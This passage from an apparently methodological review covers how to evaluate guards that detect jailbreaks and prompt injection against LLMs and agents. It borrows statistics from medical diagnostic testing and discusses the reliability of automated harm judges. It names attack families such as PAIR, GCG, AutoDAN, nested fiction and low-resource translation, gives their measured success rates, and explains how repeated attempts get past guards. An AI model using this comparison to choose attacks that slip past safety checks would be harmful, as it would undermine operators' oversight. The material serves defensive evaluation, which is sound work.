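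The TPR and FPR stay fixed only if the kinds of request stay the same and just their proportions change. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to flag AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879, yet it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agent's runs were attacks. At the same threshold, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks, so an evaluator could more than triple the measured FPR by choosing harder harmless cases.

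A single PPV is therefore rarely useful, and Ho and colleagues recommend reporting it for a range of stated base rates. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) similarly varies the base rate when testing detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data a model reads. One detector's precision fell from 89.3% with nine harmless inputs per injection to 7.0% with 999.

### Putting a price on each error

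A low PPV may be acceptable if a missed attack is far worse than a blocked harmless request. Let C be the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the expected cost per event, which here means per request:

expected cost = (1 − π) × FPR + C × π × (1 − TPR)

The best operating point is the one with the lowest expected cost. The table compares two defenses from earlier on 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Defense P has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 50%, and defense R has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 90%.

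| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost if C = 20 | Cost if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Defense P | 50 | 198 | 1,198 | 5,198 |
| Defense R | 10 | 1,980 | 2,180 | 2,980 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, P is the best choice and R is worse than no defense. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, R is clearly better than P. R prevents 40 more misses than P but causes 1,782 more false alarms, so the choice between them flips when a miss is as bad as about 45 false alarms.

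The flipping point also depends on the base rate, and is about 450 when the base rate is 0.1%. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and costs affect the best choice only through one combined ratio. Making attacks ten times rarer therefore has almost the same effect as making each miss ten times less serious.

Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate:

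net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of requests, and p_t is the threshold probability, the chance of harm above which the operator would rather stop a request than answer it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives p_t by comparing the expected gain from acting on a true case with the expected loss from acting on a false one. In the terms used here, p_t = 1/(1 + C), so the exchange rate is 1/C. In an example from *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016), a urologist would perform at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This implies that p_t is 10% and that the urologist considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

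With a C of 20, P's net benefit is 0.0040, equivalent to catching 40 attacks in 10,000 requests with no false alarms. R's is −0.0009, and a negative value means the defense does more harm than good. With a C of 100, the values are 0.0048 for P and 0.0070 for R. Net benefit always ranks defenses in the same order as expected cost.

A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t, which shows the best option at each value of p_t. At a base rate of 1%, no defense is best if C is below about 4, P is best from there to 45, and R from 45 to about 790. Above that, refusing everything is best.

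A guard with a graded score applies the rule by stopping any request whose probability of harm exceeds p_t. The score has to be a true probability at the live service's base rate, and a guard trained on a balanced dataset will usually give scores that are far too high. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a correction that amounts to rescaling the odds. Suppose a guard calibrated on half-harmful data scores a request 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. On traffic that is 1% harmful, the odds are 9 to 99, so the probability is 8.3%. The correction assumes that the live traffic differs from the calibration data only in the proportion of harmful requests.

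The expected harm from a miss also depends on how often missed attacks succeed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks missed by two production prompt-injection detectors succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as the attacks the detectors caught. If a successful attack is as bad as 100 false alarms but only 40% of missed attacks succeed, then C is 40, which makes P the better choice in the example above.

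A threshold tuned on the guard alone can be wrong for the whole system. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that the guard it tested had its highest F1 at a threshold of 0.60, but warns that this threshold may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

Ulvila and Gaffney also point out that the convex hull covers choosing between detectors but not running them together. In their example, one intrusion detector dominated another, yet acting on an alarm from either reduced the expected cost per session from about 0.009 to 0.005. This calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently. Two guards trained on similar data probably would not, so the gain from adding a second one could be much smaller.

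### When nobody agrees on the price of a miss

Some misses may be catastrophic. There is no agreement on how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one successful request for help with a biological weapon, so any value of C looks arbitrary, and a critic could reasonably call the calculation false precision.

The usual reply is that every threshold already implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. An operator who deploys P instead of R at a base rate of 1% is treating a miss as less harmful than 45 false alarms, even if nobody calculated that ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) answer a similar question about medical tests in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. They argue that if nobody can say whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low, nobody can use the prediction to make a decision.

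A threshold rule implies a relative cost for misses and false alarms even if it doesn't state one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its guard thresholds by maximising the Youden index, TPR − FPR. This minimises expected cost only if C, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, equals (1 − π)/π, which is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5 on a score calibrated on half-harmful data implies the same values of C. The paper's stricter threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful item, so it catches every known example regardless of how many false alarms result, but new attacks may still score lower.

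*SafeHarbor* (2026), a guard for AI agents, declares a "zero-tolerance principle" for safety risks. Requests that look safe enough can take a fast path around its slower checks. At the strictest setting, almost no harmful requests leaked through, but only about 10% of harmless ones got the fast path. Despite the stated principle, the recommended setting accepts a little leakage (below 0.5%) in exchange for speed, letting 23% to 25% of harmless requests take the fast path.

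The reply shows that operators can't avoid choosing a value for C, but it doesn't show that the value they chose is right. A single C is also too crude for a service that handles both insults and weapons, and separate thresholds for different harms would make more sense. Some people would reject the premise that enough small inconveniences can outweigh a catastrophe. Taken strictly, their view means operators would have to refuse every request, or not offer the service, as long as any miss is possible.

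Often the exact value of C matters less than the range it falls in. In the example, someone who sets C at 50 and someone who sets it at 700 would both choose R. Someone who sets it at 2,000 should conclude that neither defense is good enough for that kind of request.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If a guard misses each attempt with probability m and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is

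1 − (1 − m)^k.

A guard with a TPR of 90% misses 10% of attacks (m = 10%). The chance that an attacker gets past it at least once is 65% after ten tries and 88% after twenty. To keep the chance after ten tries at 10%, the guard would need a TPR of about 99%. Replacing m with m × *c*, where *c* is the rate at which the model complies with missed attacks, gives the chance of at least one harmful reply.

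False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a guard with an FPR of 1% checks 50 harmless documents during one task and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors that screen the output of an AI agent's tools, therefore also reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Many guards give the same input the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing against these guards by resending an unchanged request. But the model's own refusals can vary between attempts, because most services sample replies at random. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model that refuses a request once may still answer it harmfully on a later try.

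Requests also differ in how often they succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The share of requests that resist all k attempts is then

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function and α and β set the distribution's shape. For large k, this share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), much more slowly than under independence with one shared rate. The table compares three cases in which the average success rate on a single try is 10%. The middle column uses illustrative values of 0.5 for α and 4.5 for β.

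| Tries | Every request succeeds 10% of the time | Success rates vary between requests | 10% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 10% |

Putting an average miss rate into the simple formula can therefore greatly overstate the risk from repeated attempts. It can also understate the risk, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and may make better attempts later. Finding out which applies requires a test that allows several attempts per goal.

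Such a test also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that if a judge wrongly labels a fixed share of safe replies as harmful, it adds a floor to every success rate. On the 20 hardest prompts in its experiment, the floor for one judge was about 1.4% of replies. If those errors were independent, a goal that the model never fulfilled would still have a 76% chance of counting as a success within 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they sent unchanged requests many times. The success rate was 100% when their check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers.

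Repeated attempts also raise the base rate. Suppose 999 ordinary users each send ten harmless requests and one attacker sends a single attack. About 0.01% of the traffic is harmful, and the guard with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a PPV of 0.9%. If the attacker tries 100 times, about 1% of the traffic is harmful and the PPV rises to 47%, even though the guard's error rates are unchanged and all the true positives come from one person.

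About 96 of the 999 ordinary users would receive at least one false flag, while the attacker would receive about 90 flags. If false flags fell on users at random, an operator could easily separate the two by waiting for several flags before suspending an account. But false flags may be concentrated on certain users, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses or a security researcher who asks about malware, who could trigger the guard repeatedly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this general kind, in which the operator waits before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers.

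## What the standards for medical diagnostic tests require

Calculations of PPV and cost take a guard's TPR and FPR as given, but both rates are estimates from a study, and the study's design can change them even if the guard stays the same. Medical researchers learned this from tests that looked excellent in early studies and then disappointed doctors, such as blood tests for cancer (carcinoembryonic antigen) and bacterial infection (nitro-blue tetrazolium). Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, traced such failures to two problems. Researchers had tested too narrow a range of people with and without the disease, and they had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis.

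STARD is a checklist of what a paper on a medical test's accuracy should report. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. Bossuyt and colleagues write that sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) "are not fixed test properties", because error rates vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items. Its checklist includes who annotated the data and whether the dataset resembles the population the test is for.

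QUADAS is a tool for judging whether a study's design biased its results. *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) organised it around the selection of patients, the test under evaluation, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. In the current version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers first describe an ideal trial and then judge each accuracy estimate rather than the study as a whole.

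Checklists have had only modest effects in medicine. Bossuyt and colleagues report that papers included an average of 1.4 more items after the first STARD list appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

### Who is sampled

Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) write in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* that a study should ideally enrol everyone suspected of having the disease over some period, or a random sample of them. Many studies instead recruit known patients from one place and healthy people, such as blood donors, from another. Blood donors have few symptoms that could set off a false alarm, so the FPR comes out too low. The known patients are often clear-cut cases, so the TPR comes out too high. This problem is usually called spectrum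 bias.

A jailbreak evaluation has the same flaw if it uses only blatant attacks and everyday harmless questions. For example, a guard might flag 98% of blatant attacks but 60% of disguised ones, and 0.2% of everyday questions but 10% of harmless questions that sound risky.

| | Easy test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that are disguised | 0% | 70% |
| Share of harmless requests that sound risky | 0% | 5% |
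| TPR | 98% | 71% |
| FPR | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| PPV at a base rate of 0.1% | 33% | 9% |

A test set can also be too hard. If every harmless request in it sounded risky, this guard's measured FPR would be 10%, about 14 times its FPR on live traffic.

Multimodal test sets can also overstate a guard's accuracy when the harmful and harmless requests come from different sources. If every harmful request has writing inside an image and no harmless request does, a guard can get a perfect score by flagging images that contain writing.

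Reitsma and colleagues accept separate groups if researchers draw both at random from the same series of patients. An operator could do this by labelling a random sample of logged requests. The sample would include plenty of harmless requests, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten attacks. Most of the attacks will have to come from elsewhere, so an evaluator should report the TPR for each type of attack and let readers weight the rates by the mix of attacks they expect. A test set with separately chosen groups also can't be used to estimate the base rate, as UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out.

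Exclusions can have the same effect as poor recruitment. Reitsma and colleagues cite ultrasound studies that leave out patients with a high body mass index, who may be harder to diagnose. An evaluator who drops every request on which the annotators disagreed also removes hard cases that a deployed guard would have to classify.

### A threshold fixed in advance

When researchers choose the threshold that performs best on their data, some of that performance is luck. Reitsma and colleagues explain that the observed ROC curve fluctuates around the true one, especially in small studies, so the best-looking point is likely to be one where chance improved the results. They expect less bias in studies with at least 100 people in each group.

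One hundred harmless requests are far too few to set a threshold at a very low FPR, because the threshold then depends on a few extreme scores. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 harmless requests and reports an FPR of zero. If scores are continuous, the expected FPR on new requests of the same kind is 1/101, or about 1%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%.

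An evaluator can overfit a threshold to the requests used to choose it, so both error rates should be measured on a different set. The harmless requests in the set used to choose the threshold also need to resemble the service's traffic. Defenses that don't produce a score need the same separation, because an evaluator can just as easily overfit the wording of a safety instruction, the choice of network layers or the strength of steering.

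Researchers can also register their plans. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defenses, fixed its hypotheses and main comparisons before the first run. It also disclosed two departures from the plan, one of which was adding a pair of defenses after the original pair turned out to be impossible to measure.

### A reference standard independent of the defense

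The reference standard is the label that an evaluator takes as the truth. Any disagreement between the label and the detector counts as the detector's error, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a perfect guard is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, but annotators wrongly mark ten of the harmful requests as harmless. The guard correctly flags those ten and gets a measured FPR of 10/510, or about 2%. A claim that an FPR is below 0.1% therefore needs very accurate labels on the requests marked harmless.

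Label errors can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Reitsma and colleagues note that a study tends to underestimate accuracy if the test and the reference standard err independently, and to overestimate it if they make the same mistakes. A guard and a judge trained on similar data may both miss the same disguised attack, so the miss never appears in the results. Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on raw judge scores can give false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people, and recommends correcting the scores with a smaller set of human labels.

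Whoever assigns the labels should not know the detector's output, because it could influence them in doubtful cases. In the extreme case, called incorporation bias, the test result is part of the reference standard. This would happen if an evaluator labelled requests by a majority vote of several guards and then scored one of those guards against the vote.

For jailbreaks, the simplest way to meet this requirement is to have people label each request under a written policy before any defense is run on it. Blinding is harder when people label replies, because a stock refusal reveals that a guard has acted. The number and independence of the annotators also matter. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, an automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded, and one person, an author, checked a subset. The paper acknowledges that this compares the grader with a single informed reader rather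 than a consensus.

### The same standard for every case

Doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal, so a study that uses only biopsied patients contains too many positive scans. Researchers call this problem partial verification. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*, showed that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias the results, and derived a correction.

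Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that unbiopsied patients have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. It lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%, so the scan now appears better at identifying patients without cancer than patients with it, the reverse of the uncorrected result.

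An operator whose staff review only flagged traffic has an extreme form of this problem. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the earlier guard, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, flags 10,890 requests. Reviewers find that 900 of these are harmful, which gives a correct PPV of 8.3%. They can also estimate the FPR well, because nearly all the unreviewed requests are harmless. But they can't estimate the TPR, because the 100 missed attacks are among the 989,110 requests that nobody read. An analyst who used only the reviewed requests would calculate a TPR of 100%.

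To estimate the TPR, the reviewers have to read some of the traffic that the guard passed. If *f* is the share of traffic flagged and *q* is the share of passed requests found to be harmful in a random sample, then

TPR = *f* × PPV / [*f* × PPV + (1 − *f*) × *q*].

The estimated TPR depends heavily on a few cases. A random sample of 10,000 passed requests would contain about one missed attack on average. The estimate would be 100% if the reviewers found none, 90% if they found one, 82% if they found two and 75% if they found three. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where changing the number of cancers found after normal scans from two to one raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

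Reviewers can do better by reading more of the passed requests that scored just below the threshold and weighting each request by the inverse of its chance of selection. They still need to read some lower-scoring requests, because a well-disguised attack may have a very low score.

Even the PPV is unbiased only if the choice of which flagged requests to review depends only on the flag. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that predictive values become biased when other information about the patient also influences which patients are verified. Reviewing only the flags that users appealed would probably make a guard's PPV look too low, since people with harmless requests have more reason to appeal.

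Some studies check every case but use different standards for different cases, a design called differential verification. Reitsma and colleagues describe a test for blood clots in the lung where patients with a positive result get a CT scan and the others are only followed up. Some clots in the second group go unnoticed and count as true negatives. They also cite two analyses in which this design was associated with a diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive test in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it) up to 2.2 times higher. An operator would make the same mistake by having experts review flagged requests but assuming that passed requests were harmless unless someone reported an incident.

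### Every case accounted for

STARD requires authors to diagram what happened to every participant and explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results. In a jailbreak evaluation, such results include timeouts, empty replies, files a guard could not open, and judge verdicts a script could not read.

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 attacks, 50 give unusable results, and the defense stops 360 of the other 450. Dropping the 50 gives a TPR of 80%. Counting them all as misses gives 72%, and counting them all as detections gives 82%. Reporting the range of 72% to 82% is better than dropping the cases, because they may not be typical. For example, an unusual file format might crash the guard and also be what the attacker uses to get past it. If the live service passes any file that its guard can't open, a harmful file of that kind is a miss.

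The paper should report the full two-by-two table as counts, so that readers can recalculate every rate and see whether any cases are missing.

### Intervals on both error rates

Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Among papers that do give error bars, a common choice is the normal approximation, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the observed rate and n the number of requests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that this interval has zero width if p is 0 or 100%, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

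[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a defense flags 90 of 100 attacks, the Wilson interval for its TPR runs from 83% to 94%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of chatbot behaviour with 30 trials per condition, reports Wilson intervals throughout. When a behaviour occurred in none of the 30 trials, the upper limit was still 11.4%.

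A quick rule gives an upper limit on the FPR when a test produces no false positives. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent harmless requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. A result of zero false positives in 100 harmless requests is therefore compatible with a true FPR of up to about 3%. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because it comes from a two-sided interval.

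The table shows roughly how many harmless requests an evaluator needs for the upper limit to reach a given FPR.

| False positives seen | Requests needed for 1% | Requests needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The figure of 3,000 is a bare minimum. A guard with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, would produce at least one false positive in 3,000 requests about 78% of the time.

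These figures also hold only if requests are independent, and jailbreak test sets often contain many variants of the same request. If an evaluator applies ten attack templates to each of 100 harmful goals, and results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. The same problem affects a set of 3,000 paraphrases of 100 harmless questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals were unreliable for small clustered datasets even after the standard adjustment for clustering.

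Confidence intervals measure only random error, so a very large test set of obvious attacks and plainly harmless questions gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### Comparing two defenses on the same prompts

Two defenses may look different only because their evaluators used different prompts. In *QUADAS-C*, which extends QUADAS to comparisons between tests, Yang, Mallett and colleagues prefer studies that give every participant both tests or randomly assign each participant to one. Both tests should also be checked against the same reference standard. Running both defenses on every prompt is usually easy, and it allows a more sensitive analysis. Here is an invented result for 200 attacks.

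| | B flags | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 151 | 19 |
| A misses | 5 | 25 |

Defense A has a TPR of 85% and defense B has 78%. Treating these as results from separate sets of attacks would give a p-value of 0.07, which most researchers would call inconclusive. McNemar's test uses only the 24 attacks that one defense detected and the other missed. If the defenses were equally good, each would be equally likely to detect any of these attacks, but A detected 19 of them. The exact p-value is 0.007, and the 95% interval for the difference in TPR runs from about 2 to 12 percentage points.

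The evaluator has to repeat the comparison on the harmless prompts, because A may flag more prompts of every kind. Yang and colleagues also ask whether researchers gave one test an advantage. In a jailbreak paper, that could mean tuning the new defense carefully while running its rivals at their default settings.

### Where the analogy with medicine fails

Unlike patients taking a diagnostic test, attackers adapt to avoid detection. Suppose a guard flags 95% of attacks of four types and 40% of a fifth. Its average TPR over equal numbers of each is 84%, but an attacker who tries all five will soon settle on the fifth. A confidence interval around 84% then no longer applies, because it was calculated for an equal mix of the five types. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* acknowledges that its own results have this limit, since it tested two attack families, each with one fixed optimisation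 method, and not an opponent who could switch strategies.

Evaluators can partly allow for this by reporting the worst attack type as well as the average, and by letting attackers adapt to the defense under test. They can specify the attacker's budget, access and stopping rule in advance, though not the prompts an adaptive attack will use. Testing defense B with attacks optimised against defense A favours B, so each defense should face attacks optimised against it, with the same budget. Evaluators can still pair the results by harmful goal.

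The other difference is that what counts as "harmful" depends on a policy. A request for working code that exploits a known software flaw may be routine at a security firm and forbidden on a homework service for children. Flagging it would be a false positive for the firm and a true positive for the homework service. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. For example, laboratories use different cut-offs to define a urinary tract infection. Evaluators should publish the policy behind their labels and, where safety allows, the labels and verdicts for individual requests, so that an operator with another policy can recalculate the rates.

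The medical rules apply most fully to the FPR. Ordinary users are not trying to defeat the guard, so a random sample of their requests is a good guide to next month's traffic, provided the service and its users stay much the same. For the TPR, the rules on labels, verification and missing cases still prevent errors in scoring the attacks an evaluator ran, but they can't make those attacks representative of what people will try after the defense is public.

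## Studies of the judges that label harm and refusal

Expert labels for thousands of replies are expensive, so most jailbreak papers use an automatic judge as their reference standard. A judge has its own true- and false-positive rates, and its mistakes carry over into the ASR and the over-refusal rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore treat an ASR as an estimate of how often replies meet some criterion for harm, which the judge only approximates.

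### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a script that searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Some studies count every reply without a match as a successful attack. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) uses a phrase list only to count refusals, but the list also contains "illegal", "can't" and "Hello!". A helpful reply that calls something illegal in its first sentence would therefore count as a refusal.

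A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled replies. The HarmBench classifier outputs yes or no, while BeaverDam-7B outputs a score, to which Tan and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.5.

The third kind is a general language model with a written rubric. A widely used rubric is StrongREJECT, published in 2024, which measures how useful a reply is to someone making a forbidden request. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* is 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*v*) it is. The score is

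(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *v* − 2) / 8,

so a reply rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75. The rubric tells an unsure judge to give the higher rating, which amounts to a low threshold for calling a reply harmful.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can greatly change its results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions and applied them to replies from six models. The measured rate of harmful replies varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure shifted the rate by up to 20.1 points.

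Human raters are the usual check on all of these, but they disagree too. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports agreement among people who rated replies from multimodal models, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.79 among US English raters and 0.67 among Mexican Spanish raters, but only 0.53 overall.

### Harm and refusal are separate labels

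Evaluators compute the ASR from harm labels and the refusal rate from refusal labels. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because many replies are neither harmful nor refusals. For this reason, Tan and colleagues gave their annotators three options. Of 1,435 replies to harmless requests, the annotators marked 45 (3.1%) as harmful, 108 (7.6%) as refusals and 1,282 (89.3%) as harmless answers.

A multimodal model's reply can also miss the point because the model misread the image. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies on a five-point scale whose middle level means safe but useless. Of the 38 replies in which they found that the model had clearly misread the image, 25 were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe and 4 were safe and useful, so a misreading can't automatically count as a safe outcome, let alone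 a detection. *MMJailBench* (2026) labels misread instructions separately and reports a second ASR that excludes them from the denominator.

In some languages, invalid replies, meaning those neither safe nor unsafe, are too common to ignore. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o judged 94 of 311 Swahili replies from a Llama model to be invalid, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 71 of 315 to be invalid.

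Judges also define "refusal" differently. The StrongREJECT rubric counts a reply with no relevant content as a refusal, which is sensible for measuring whether replies give useful harmful information. An evaluator who reused that label to calculate the system's TPR would count attacks the system had merely misunderstood as detected.

### One set of attacks under three procedures

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open text models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the responses with keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table shows ASRs averaged over the three models.

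| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (an optimised suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
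| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the strongest attack under keyword matching and the weakest under the rubric judge. Replies that only translate the request back into English contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes. The classifier and the rubric judge differ in more than strictness, since the classifier's success rate was lower for DeepInception (0% against 37.3%) but higher for translation.

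Keyword matching doesn't always give the highest success count. For persuasive prompts on Vicuna, it counted 46 of the 50 goals as successes, while the rubric judge counted all 50. If both scored the same replies, then for at least four goals, a reply contained a refusal phrase but the rubric judge still rated it useful.

The study can't establish which procedure is most accurate, because Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the replies. The rubric judge was also not independent of the attacks, since the same Qwen model wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. The experiment in which Llama 2 answered each unchanged request 100 times gives the rubric judge some informal support. Its ASR estimate of 50% was closer than the classifier's 80% to the figure of about 42% from one author's manual review.

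The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking even with the same judge. On Vicuna, rewriting first had an ASR of 64% under the rubric judge, and DeepInception had 32%. But rewriting had five separate searches per goal with up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single reply. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies per goal, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the reply limit alone may not explain its fall. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the full runs to see how much the rates vary by chance. Still, the gap between the two attacks shifted by 82 points, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison of defenses in which the attackers had different budgets.

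### Judges compared with people

Tan and colleagues provide the most detailed multimodal evidence. They placed harmful and harmless requests in short comic strips and other formats, and collected replies from 20 models. Two annotators labelled each of 2,869 replies, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares three judges and their majority vote with those labels. A false positive here is a harmless reply that the judge labelled harmful.

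| Judge | FPR, harmful requests | Miss rate, harmful requests | FPR, harmless requests | Miss rate, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.9% | 16.5% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0% | 24.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| BeaverDam-7B | 10.8% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 18.3% | 23.4% | 42.2% |

All three judges missed a larger share of the harmful replies when the request was harmless, and two of them also raised far more false alarms. The majority vote flagged 352 of the 1,435 replies to harmless requests, although people found only 45 of them harmful. Judging by its miss rate, about 26 of its flags were correct, a PPV of 7%. Replies that used sensitive vocabulary innocently caused some of the errors. The miss rates for harmless requests are rough because they are based on only 45 harmful replies, which came from just ten harmless prompts, according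 to the paper.

Noe and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it sees the image and a human-written reference answer. They used 400 replies to Japanese prompts. People rated roughly a tenth of the replies unsafe.

| Judge, with the image | Unsafe replies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reference answer | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 45% |
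| GPT-4o, with reference answer | 70% | 30% |

Without a reference answer, both judges missed about two thirds of the unsafe replies. With one, GPT-4o caught more of them but also began to penalise safe replies for being curt. Dividing the share caught by the precision gives the ratio of flagged replies to truly unsafe ones. The reference answer raises this ratio from about 0.8 to 2.3 for GPT-4o, which would roughly triple the measured rate of unsafe replies with no change in the models being tested. GPT-4o also scored GPT-5, a model from the same developer, an average of 0.85 points higher than humans did on the five-point scale.

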